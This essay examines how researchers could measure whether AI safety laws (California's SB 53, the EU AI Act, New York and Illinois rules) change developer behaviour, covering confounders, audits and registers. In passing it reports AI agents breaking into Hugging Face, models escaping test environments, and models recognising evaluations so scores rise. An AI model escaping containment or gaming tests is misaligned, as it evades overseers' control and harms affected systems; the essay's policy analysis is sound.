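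Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive gave TIME the same reason, saying unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

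SB 53 doesn't require pause pledges, so what happened to them gives researchers some idea of how competition affects safety commitments that no law protects. If the commitments that SB 53 does cover would have weakened in the same way without the law, it may have prevented a good deal of loosening, and an unchanged framework would be a success.

The comparison may exaggerate the decline, because a pledge to stop developing a product is among the hardest promises for a company to keep. Competition could lead companies to drop that pledge but still keep easier ones, such as publishing test results.

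SB 53 could also have caused some of the loosening, because the penalty for breaking a framework gives companies a reason to delete promises they might not keep. It is unlikely to have been the main reason at Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for it for about a year, so he began in early 2025, before California's expert working group had finished the report that SB 53 implements. The law might still have affected when Anthropic made the change.

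Karnofsky also disputes that the rewrite is a retreat, saying its main purpose was to fix design flaws. Under the old policy, reaching a higher capability level would have required protections that he thought Anthropic couldn't build in time without stopping development, perhaps for years. This put pressure on the company's judgement of how dangerous its models were. Karnofsky is defending his own work, but two outsiders, Williams and Freund, partly agree. They reacted badly to the rewrite at first but came to see it more positively, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. If they are right, deleting the pledge changed the document much more than it changed what Anthropic would do.

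The law may also have contributed to what Anthropic added. Williams and Freund note that the new Risk Reports appear broadly consistent with the regular summaries that SB 53 requires and with reports under the EU's Code. Anthropic presents the reports as part of a voluntary policy, but a company that already has to prepare such assessments for regulators can publish a version of them with little extra work. A single score for the whole policy would subtract a loss the law probably didn't cause from a gain it may have helped to cause.

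### The case that developers would have kept publishing

Developers may have had good commercial reasons to keep publishing even without a law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that much of SB 53 codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow, and suggests that transparency reports and risk assessments could become normal expectations in procurement, fundraising and acquisitions. A bank that buys access to a model, for example, wants to know how the developer tested it. The transparency scores in the comparison of developers fit this explanation, since firms that sell mainly to businesses disclosed far more than the rest.

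Voluntary policies also led to some safeguards before either law applied. Karnofsky believes that, without something like the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that bypass a model's restrictions. The policy gave researchers a reason to develop *classifiers*, separate systems that block dangerous questions and answers, and made many departments cooperate in running them. This is an insider's judgement about a counterfactual, with the same weakness as a company's claim that a law changed its behaviour. But Anthropic switched on the safeguards in May 2025, more than two months before the EU duties began.

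Commercial demand is a less convincing explanation for other disclosures. Business customers had been buying models for years, yet none of the six large developers that the Dublin group checked in January 2026 had published a training-data summary under the Act. Demand also did not lead xAI to explain any of its framework revisions. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines approached. This is consistent with the laws having an effect, but much stronger models came out in the same months.

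Without the laws, developers would probably have continued to publish frameworks while weakening the expensive parts, because customers have reasons to ask for documents but few would pay extra for a promise to stop development. If so, SB 53 would have added few new frameworks, and any larger effect would be on whether companies keep commitments that cost them money or time.

### How much the models changed between the legal dates

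In the year to February 2026, the EU duties began and SB 53 was signed and took effect. Over the same year, the programming tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew from ones that take a person under ten minutes to ones that take about half an hour, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Leading systems also reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. More of these gains than before came from training after the initial run and from giving models more computing power to work out each answer.

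AI capabilities kept advancing after SB 53 took effect. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos wrote working attacks for software vulnerabilities it had found, in some cases for under $50 per run, according to the Future of Life Institute. Models from mid-2025 and mid-2026 therefore pose quite different risks, and differences between their safety documents reflect that change as well as any effect of the law.

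### How stronger models change the indicators

A stronger model can trigger safeguards under its developer's own framework, which typically requires certain protections once a model reaches some level of capability. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. SB 53 was not yet in force, and much of this happened before the EU duties took effect.

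OpenAI is the hardest case for dating an effect. On 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "high" risk for cybersecurity at launch. A researcher who compared OpenAI's cyber safeguards before and after 1 January would find a clear increase. But OpenAI had set the threshold in its Preparedness Framework before the law took effect, and the model would probably have reached it without SB 53. The law might still have made OpenAI follow the framework more carefully, since breaking it now carries a penalty. The dispute over which safeguards the framework required shows that following it was not a formality.

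Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is also partly a matter of judgement. Anthropic says that its models have approached its thresholds without clear evidence that they had crossed them, and that it added the safeguards as a precaution. Fear of a lawsuit could lead a developer to declare a threshold crossed earlier than it otherwise would, in which case the law has affected the safeguards, but competition could also lead it to delay the declaration because the next level of safeguards is expensive.

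Fixed tests also stop being informative as models improve. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so these tests can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Longer studies are more informative, but Anthropic says they take so long that more powerful models are available by the end, so the results may be out of date. An extensive laboratory trial that the company supported had ambiguous results.

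Tests of safe behaviour have a similar problem near the maximum score. If a model already refuses 97 of 100 harmful requests, a law that halved its remaining failures would raise the score by only 1.5 points, which could easily be smaller than the random variation between test runs. A model that refused only 60 would gain 20 points from the same proportional improvement. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a score may rise because the model recognises the test.

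Finally, stronger models do more work for more people. At least 700 million people now use leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. Dividing incidents by the number of users corrects for part of this growth, but an agent that works for hours has many more chances to do harm than a chatbot that answers one question:

incidents = uses × actions per use × chance of harm per action

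Suppose that uses grow by half, the number of actions in each use doubles, and a law halves the chance of harm per action. Incidents then rise by 50% (1.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 1.5) and incidents per use stay the same, although the law made each action half as dangerous.

### When adjusting for capability helps and when it misleads

The usual response to a confounder is to adjust for it, which here means comparing models of equal capability. Whether this works depends on what affects what. In the simplified diagram below, each arrow means "affects":

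technical progress → capability of released models → harm

law → safeguards → harm

law → release decisions → capability of released models

Fast capability change is a problem for before-and-after comparisons because models released under a law are more capable than earlier ones for reasons unrelated to it. Comparing models of equal capability removes this problem. If the law affects only safeguards, any remaining difference in safety indicators is the law's effect.

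The third line makes the adjustment misleading. If a risk assessment under SB 53 leads a developer to hold back its strongest model, the lower capability of the model it releases is one of the law's effects, and adjusting for capability removes that effect from the estimate. Econometricians call a variable like this a *bad control*.

Suppose a researcher tests a developer's main model on 100 harmful hacking tasks. Capability is the number of tasks the model can complete with its filters off. Before the law, the filters let through half of the tasks the model could complete.

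| | Capability (filters off) | Share let through | Harmful tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| A year later, without the law | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| A year later, if the law improves the filters | 60 | 40% | 24 |
| A year later, if the law also delays the strongest model | 50 | 40% | 20 |

If the law only improves the filters, the number of harmful tasks completed rises from 20 to 24. A model with a capability of 60 would have completed 30 with the old filters, so adjusting for capability gives the correct effect, 24 − 30 = −6. A simple before-and-after comparison gives +4, which wrongly suggests that the law made things worse.

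If the law also delays the strongest model, the number of harmful tasks completed stays at 20, and the simple comparison finds no effect. Without the law, the number would have been 30, so the true effect is 20 − 30 = −10. The adjusted estimate compares the released model with one that has the same capability and the old filters, which would have completed 25 tasks, so it gives 20 − 25 = −5. It misses half of the benefit because the researcher adjusted for capability, which the law itself had reduced.

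Adjusting for capability can also introduce bias. Suppose the law makes developers more reluctant to release strong models, and one developer under the law releases a model as strong as that of a developer outside it. Something probably pushed the first developer to overcome its reluctance, such as a rival's launch. If the same pressure also led it to cut its testing short, the law would wrongly appear to have caused the poorer testing when the two developers are compared at equal capability.

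Researchers can avoid this problem by adjusting for a measure of progress that the law couldn't have changed, such as the capability level predicted for each later date by extending the trend from before the law was passed. In the example, a forecast of 60 would recover the full effect of −10. The method assumes that the old trend would have continued, which is a strong assumption in a field where developers keep finding new training methods. The capability of the best model anywhere would be a worse measure because the law could have affected it too, since the developers with the best models are mostly the ones that the laws cover.

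### Other events of 2026

Several events that had nothing to do with safety legislation, or only an indirect connection to it, happened close to the legal dates:

| When | Event | Nearby legal date | What it could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | President Trump's order to challenge state AI laws | SB 53 takes effect, 1 January 2026 | How seriously developers prepare for SB 53 |
| June 2026 | The Commerce Department orders the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 under export controls | EU enforcement begins, 2 August 2026 | Which models people can use |
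| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | The same | Security, containment and disclosure of incidents |
| August and September 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some of their training | The same | The number and timing of new models |
| September 2026 | The voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside assessment | New York and Illinois laws begin, 1 January 2027 | Audits and internal controls |

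The Hugging Face intrusion is probably the biggest problem for a study of EU enforcement. OpenAI revealed its role on 21 July, twelve days before the Commission could start fining providers. If developers tightened security that August in their test environments for dangerous models, they may have feared a fine, a similar accident or bad publicity. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, partly about security, so even an internal document from September might mention both the intrusion and the Act.

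The June order shows that a government can change which models are available without a safety statute. The Future of Life Institute says the department ordered the suspension within days of Fable 5's release, and that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. A researcher who saw weaker models on the market that summer and concluded that SB 53 or the AI Act had made developers more cautious would be wrong, at least for these models.

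The White House accord could undermine the most promising comparison among the state laws, the one that isolates the Illinois audit duty. Six large companies have voluntarily accepted some form of outside assessment, more than a year before the audits begin. If they have already hired assessors by then, the Illinois duty may appear to have little effect. But it might keep the assessments going after political interest in the voluntary accord fades, and a study of its first year would miss that.

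Incidents can also bias estimates by prompting new laws. Suppose that developers usually have about ten containment failures a year but had thirty in 2026, partly by bad luck, and that California widened its reporting rules in response. The number would probably fall in 2027 even if the new rules had no effect, because a more ordinary year tends to follow an unusually bad one (*regression to the mean*). This bias matters for any amendment that follows the summer's incidents, and comparing against several earlier years would reduce it.

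### Partial remedies

A researcher can reduce these problems by following individual model releases instead of calendar years. With several releases from each developer, a simple model is:

safeguards = developer's baseline + b × capability + d × law

Here *b* is how much safeguards grow with each unit of capability, and *d* is the effect of the law on models released under it. The baseline accounts for lasting differences between companies such as Anthropic and xAI. The estimate of *d* depends on the assumption that capability and safeguards have a steady relationship. Company thresholds make that doubtful, because safeguards jump when a model crosses one. The researcher can add a term for whether the model has reached a threshold, but this requires models that reached one both before and after the law.

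OpenAI has no such examples for cyber risk, because its first launch of a model rated "high" came after SB 53 took effect. No adjustment to data from its earlier releases can show how it would have treated such a model without the law. The nearest substitute is the biological safeguards of 2025, which show how developers responded when they reached a threshold that was not backed by a Californian penalty. Using them assumes that companies take the two risks equally seriously, even though filters that block hacking also annoy many paying programmers.

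Scores relative to capability avoid some of this. In the hacking example, the researcher could report the share of harmful tasks that get past the filters, which falls from 50% to 40%, instead of the number completed. This requires a version of the model without filters, which outsiders rarely have, although the AI Office can demand access to a model. The relative score also assumes that filters are equally hard to build for weak and strong models. If a stronger model can hide harmful answers better, the share that gets through would rise without the law, and the score would understate the law's effect. The score also leaves out any benefit from delaying the strongest model.

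A *placebo outcome* is one that the law shouldn't affect but the confounders should. If it changes as much as the outcome of interest, the confounders are the more likely explanation. A researcher could use errors in news summaries to check for a general improvement in the models, and company policies on military use, which SB 53 doesn't govern, to check for a general loosening of company policies. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military applications between 2024 and 2026. This is consistent with competition weakening voluntary restrictions in general, though defence contracts also bring in revenue, which most safety commitments don't.

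Subtracting a placebo outcome from the real one is riskier than using it as a warning of confounding, because the subtraction is valid only if the confounder affects both by the same amount. Greater capability can push them in opposite directions. For example, a better model makes fewer mistakes in a news summary but can also give a hacker more useful help. Pause pledges would be a poor placebo for SB 53 because, although the law doesn't require them, its penalty for breaking a framework gives companies a reason to delete the pledges.

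If none of these remedies shows what would have happened without the law, the researcher can report *bounds*, the range of effects consistent with stated assumptions. In the earlier example, 100 commitments were still in place a year after SB 53 took effect. If the number without the law could have been as low as 80 because of competition or as high as 110 because of customers' demands, the law's effect was between −10 and +20, so the data don't show whether it helped.

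Stronger assumptions narrow the range. If developers would have made no net additions to their commitments without the law, the counterfactual is at most 100, and the effect can't be negative. Suppose also that a tenth of similar commitments outside the law's scope disappeared over the year. If the covered commitments would have declined no faster without the law, the counterfactual is at least 90, and the effect is between 0 and +10. Critics can dispute each assumption separately. For example, someone who thinks that SB 53 itself caused companies to drop the uncovered commitments should reject the upper limit of +10.

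Bounds can also be used when it is unclear what delayed a model. In the hacking example, the released model had a capability of 50 instead of 60. If the law caused the whole delay, its effect is −10. If a federal export order would have caused the same delay without the law, the effect is −5. A researcher who can't determine what caused the delay should report an effect between −10 and −5. This range assumes that the law improved the filters and didn't shorten any delay.

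## Designing future comparisons before the rules take effect

Many of the problems with studying SB 53 and the EU duties exist because nobody collected the necessary data before those laws took effect. For the three rules that have yet to start, researchers can still choose the comparison, collect baseline data and state in advance which result would be evidence against an effect.

| | New York, January 2027 | Older models in the EU, August 2027 | Illinois audits, January 2028 |
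|---|---|---|---|
| Treated group | Critical safety incidents at frontier developers | General-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 | Framework commitments on catastrophic risk |
| Comparison group | Incidents outside the legal definition | Specialised models from the same providers | Commitments on topics that the audit leaves out |
| Indicator | Days until the developer reports or discloses the incident | Facts about the training data that are public, out of ten | Share of commitments that the developer visibly kept |
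| Baseline to collect now | Delays in 2026 | Saved pages for every older model | Saved frameworks, then a check of conduct in 2027 |
| Result against an effect | Delays stay the same, or shrink as much for other incidents | The number rises no more than for specialised models | The share rises no more than for other topics |

All three designs compare incidents, models or commitments instead of companies, because there are only a handful of leading US developers and the laws cover nearly all of them.

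### New York: how quickly developers report

The RAISE Act repeats much of SB 53 for the same companies, so an effect is most likely to show where the two laws differ. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that it did. New York's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation, the figure Morrison Foerster gives, and $3 million for later ones, according to the governor's announcement, carried in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*.

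A developer that has just reported an incident to New York has little reason to wait another twelve days before reporting it to California. New York's law could therefore shorten the reporting delays recorded in California. California's Office of Emergency Services could publish the median delay for 2026 and for 2027 without naming any company.

Most escapes from test environments fall outside the legal definition, so researchers can use them as a comparison by counting the days until the company discloses each one publicly. If companies also became quicker to disclose these escapes, a general move towards openness after the Hugging Face intrusion would be a more likely explanation than the deadline. Illinois starts its own 72-hour deadline on the same day, so the study can estimate only the two laws' combined effect. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Governor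 Hochul signed the final text in March 2026, so some developers may have sped up their disclosures that year, before the deadline applies.

The narrow definition may leave California with no reports for 2026. The researcher should state now that there would be no test in that case, to avoid being tempted later to switch to whichever indicator happened to improve.

### Older models in the EU

Since the duty clearly produces summaries, the indicator is the number of facts about a model's training data that are public anywhere. The comparison group is specialised models from the same providers, such as speech recognisers, which the duty doesn't cover. Newer general-purpose models would be a poor comparison because the duty already covers them and providers may still be improving their summaries.

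Researchers need to list the older models now, because providers may withdraw some before the deadline. Suppose 40 older models are on the market in December 2026, providers withdraw ten, and 24 of the remaining 30 have a summary by the end of 2027. Then 80% of the models still on the market have a summary, but only 60% of those on the original list do. The law may have caused some of the ten withdrawals, while others would have happened anyway because the models were obsolete. Comparing the withdrawal rate with the rate at which providers retire newer models at the same age would help to separate the two.

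The baseline for a few models has to come from web archives. Microsoft has already published summaries for some of its older Phi models, so a page saved today would include part of the rules' effect.

### Illinois: whether audited promises are kept

In the Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the duty to have a framework begins on 1 January 2028, the same day as the audits, while the transparency reports have no later start date of their own. Law firms had disagreed on this point. LegiScan's record of the bill, *IL SB0315*, lists no House amendments, so this is probably the final wording. The shared date should cause few problems for a study of the audits, because the same companies already publish frameworks under SB 53.

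Auditors must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements, which include following its own framework, and describe any material deviations. The number of deviations has no baseline before 2028 and would also fall if auditors became more lenient, so a better indicator is one that outsiders can measure in both 2027 and 2029. For example, a researcher could check whether the developer kept commitments that can be checked publicly, such as a promise to involve outside testers before each release. Commitments on large-scale manipulation, which the EU's Code covers and the state laws don't, could serve as the comparison.

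Developers have already begun to adapt, so the baseline should include documents from before May 2026. OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework on the day the Illinois House passed the bill, and designed it to match the three state laws, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Other changes may be harder to see. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns that audit findings could become evidence in litigation and advises companies to review the role of legal privilege, so a cautious company might write less down.

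A company that grows past the law's $500 million line becomes subject to audits 90 days after it qualifies or in January 2028, whichever is later. Mondaq reports a projection that about 30 models will exceed the law's computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If some of these models come from growing companies, audits will start at different times for different developers, and later studies may be able to use the companies not yet audited as a comparison.

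### Pre-registration

Researchers *pre-register* a study by publishing a dated plan of the analysis before they know the outcome. This stops them from trying many versions and reporting the one that gives the most striking result. Suppose a law has no effect, and a researcher tries 20 independent analyses that each have a 5% chance of wrongly finding one. The chance that at least one does so is:

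1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

Analyses of the same data aren't independent, so the real chance of at least one false positive would be lower, but still far above 5%. The choice of firms can change the result considerably. In the comparison of signatories and non-signatories of the EU's Code, it moved the estimate from about +2 to +24 points.

For the Illinois audits, a plan would name the developers and commitments, the rules for judging whether a developer kept a commitment, and the date from which the law could have had an effect. It would also specify how to treat a company that publishes nothing, as xAI did with its revisions. Researchers can also plan for some foreseeable events, such as Congress overriding the state laws, by stating in advance whether the study would then stop or estimate the effect of a law that developers expected to disappear.

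The plan should state the smallest effect the study could reliably detect. If that is 30 points and the estimate is 5, the result is inconclusive, and the plan makes it harder for anyone to present the result as proof that audits don't work. Pre-registration doesn't remove confounding, though, so a study with a bad comparison group gives a biased answer even if the researcher chose the group two years earlier.

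### A public register of model releases

Most of these designs need the same basic information: when each model came out, how capable it was and which safety documents came with it. No public list seems to combine all three. A useful register would record, for each model:

- the exact version, its release date in each region and the date of its withdrawal;
- its scores on a fixed set of capability tests, run in the same way each time;
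- a saved copy of each safety document and every later edit;
- whether outsiders can check the evidence behind the main safety claims.

The register should also include models below the legal thresholds, since they are often the only possible comparison group.

The state laws will supply some of this. SB 53 already requires the release date, and Illinois requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, so a program could copy them into the register.

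Internal models are harder to cover, but they matter because one of the models behind the Hugging Face intrusion was unreleased. California and New York require regular summaries of the risks from internal use but specify little of their content. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) suggest that developers report scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which test AI research engineering and programming, at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Developers would also disclose how long the models work without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

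A reading every 90 days would suit an interrupted time series much better than a framework that changes once a year. Charnock and colleagues concede that the two tests may be close to saturation for the strongest models, so the questions about human oversight may stay informative for longer. They propose publishing only summaries and sending sensitive details to regulators or auditors. A register of the summaries alone would still show whether, for example, human review was becoming rarer.

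The register would be misleading if it treated every published safety result as equally solid. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, propose three levels of disclosure for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference:

| Level | Who can check the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
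| Public | Anyone can rerun the test | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | Strong conclusions, with qualifications |
| Restricted | Nobody outside the developer | Context only, not a claim that a model is safe enough to release |

Authors would list every safety claim in a paper, its scope and the material needed to check it. The proposal applies to conference papers, but many of the claims that matter under SB 53 appear in system cards, which conferences don't review. A register could still use the same labels. If a developer moved its biological risk tests from the restricted to the controlled level after the Illinois audits began, that would be a measurable change in how far others could check its claims, even if the test scores stayed the same.

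### Randomised inspections and audits

A legislature can't easily apply a safety law to a random half of developers, but a regulator can choose at random which ones to inspect more closely while the law applies to everyone. Random selection avoids regression to the mean, which distorts ordinary inspection records because inspectors tend to visit after accidents and complaints.

California's workplace safety regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compares 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% and injury costs by 26% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others. The study found no evidence that inspections harmed employment, sales, credit ratings or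 business survival.

This is strong evidence about the effect of inspections, but not about the effect of the safety law, which applied to all 818 workplaces. It also leaves out any benefit from the possibility of an inspection, which could have made the uninspected workplaces safer too. A randomised study of AI audits would have the same limits.

Another problem with private audits is that the audited company often chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on this problem with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Comparison plants hired their own auditors as usual. For 233 randomly chosen plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had independent staff repeat some measurements. In the second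 year, they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

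The Illinois law forbids financial ties between developer and auditor and bars payment that depends on the result, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, a body that oversees auditors, and new payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Illinois could test such changes once several audit firms are active, for example by having a second team repeat a random sample of each auditor's checks.

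### What an AI version would need

The workplace study had an injury count that didn't depend on the inspectors. AI has no equivalent, so somebody other than the auditor would have to run a fixed set of tests on both audited and unaudited models instead.

The audit also has to be deep enough to change something. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the first, where auditors rely heavily on information from the company. The second requires more access to confidential material, and the top two aren't yet feasible. If a randomised study found that first-level audits had no effect, that would be little evidence about deeper ones. There is some evidence that closer access helps people find real problems. Charnock and colleagues cite a researcher at METR who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security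 systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

The small number of developers is the hardest constraint. If a regulator randomly chose three of six companies for extra scrutiny, there would be only 20 possible selections, and the smallest possible p-value would be 0.05. Randomising within companies allows more possible assignments, and there are three main ways to do it.

A regulator could randomly select individual models for a deeper audit, such as 16 of the 32 that eight developers might release in a year. But if auditors find a flaw in one model, the company will probably fix it in its other models, and this spillover would make the estimated effect of the audits too small.

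Drawing risk areas might work better, because different specialists often handle them. For each release, a lottery could pick two of the four risks in the EU's Code for close outside testing. If the developer learned the result in advance, it could move staff to the chosen areas. Suppose this raises test scores by six points in the chosen areas and lowers them by two in the others. The comparison gives eight points, but the average improvement across the four areas is only two:

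estimate = 6 − (−2) = 8

average effect = (6 + 6 − 2 − 2) ÷ 4 = 2

The regulator can reduce this bias by holding the lottery after the developer finishes its own assessment. The study would then show how far the developer's claims differ from an outsider's findings, and whether the gap narrows in the chosen areas at the next release.

The third option is to audit every company but decide the order by lottery. Six companies audited in six successive months can be ordered in 720 ways, so the p-value could in principle be as low as 1/720. Noisy indicators would still hide a modest effect, and all six companies would know that an audit was coming. For the Illinois audits, developers would have to agree to the order, because the law requires each of them to hire an auditor once a year but doesn't let the state set the month.

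Drawing risk areas at random after the developer's own assessment is probably the best of the three, at least for the first study. It gives several comparisons for each release, and every model still gets some scrutiny. New York may soon be able to try it. Its new Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University will independently evaluate advanced AI systems, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The draw should decide only where the extra testing goes after every model has had a basic check, so that no urgent warning is left to chance.

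### The evaluations that the laws require

The AI Act and SB 53 require developers to assess their models and governments to review the rules. Neither law requires an estimate of what the rules changed.

Article 112 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to evaluate how the AI Office is functioning by 2 August 2028. The Commission must also report on the whole Act by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that, and assess enforcement by 2 August 2031. The 2029 report must pay attention to the resources of national authorities, penalties, technical standards and the number of companies entering the market. These topics cover how the system is running, but information about them would not establish whether any model had become safer.

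California's review starts sooner and covers less. From 1 January 2027, its Department of Technology must assess new evidence every year and recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and the two tiers of developer. New York's new oversight office will also issue yearly reports, according to the governor's announcement. Illinois's first report, due by 1 January 2029, will include anonymised information on incidents and any recommended changes to the law.

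None of these provisions prevents an agency from doing more. Illinois, for example, may include any information it considers relevant to frontier model safety. Publishing reporting delays would take little effort and give outside researchers one of the data series they need.

### Whether rules should wait for evidence

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Newsom's expert working group (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that fields such as medicine often give priority to randomised trials, but argues that AI is too young a science for that standard. When governments decide whether to act, the group would also count historical comparisons, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence. It points out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm.

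Bommasani and colleagues take the term "evidence dilemma" from an international expert report led by Yoshua Bengio. Rules based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave a society unprepared or make it too late to act. The objection to demanding studies like the ones above is that they could become a reason to wait. The first audits in Illinois are more than a year away, and comparing two rounds would take until at least 2029, when models will have changed a great deal. Even in the three months between their draft in March 2025 and the final version in June, Bommasani and colleagues say, evidence grew that AI could help novices with dangerous weapons and that developers could lose control of models.

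They reply that governments should adopt policies that produce evidence, such as disclosure, access for outside researchers and incident reporting. On this view, a government can act and learn at the same time because the rule itself supplies the data. SB 53 largely follows this approach. The designs above don't require delaying a law either, since researchers can save documents and register a plan while a bill is still in committee.

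The reply is weaker for rules that go beyond disclosure. A duty to publish a framework is cheap to meet and easy to reverse, but a mandatory audit costs more and depends on judgements for which there are few agreed standards. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that the trade group TechNet objected that the Illinois bill would make private firms reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. Lawmakers also moved the start from 2027 to 2028, which gives auditors another year to prepare and researchers another year to record a baseline.

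Supporters of quick action sometimes mistake evidence of a danger for evidence that a particular rule works. The nuclear example justifies taking a risk seriously before anyone has been hurt, but it doesn't show that annual audits reduce the risk, or that they do so better than, say, unannounced tests by a government laboratory. A legislator can reasonably pass an audit law because of the danger and still want to find out whether it works, especially if an ineffective rule would otherwise stay in place and make everyone feel safer.

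Evaluation also carries a political risk for people who favour regulation. With so few developers, a well-run study could easily miss a real benefit, and opponents could then cite it as proof that the law failed. This risk is a good reason to publish the smallest detectable effect in advance. The baseline is still worth collecting, because without one, supporters won't be able to show that the law worked.
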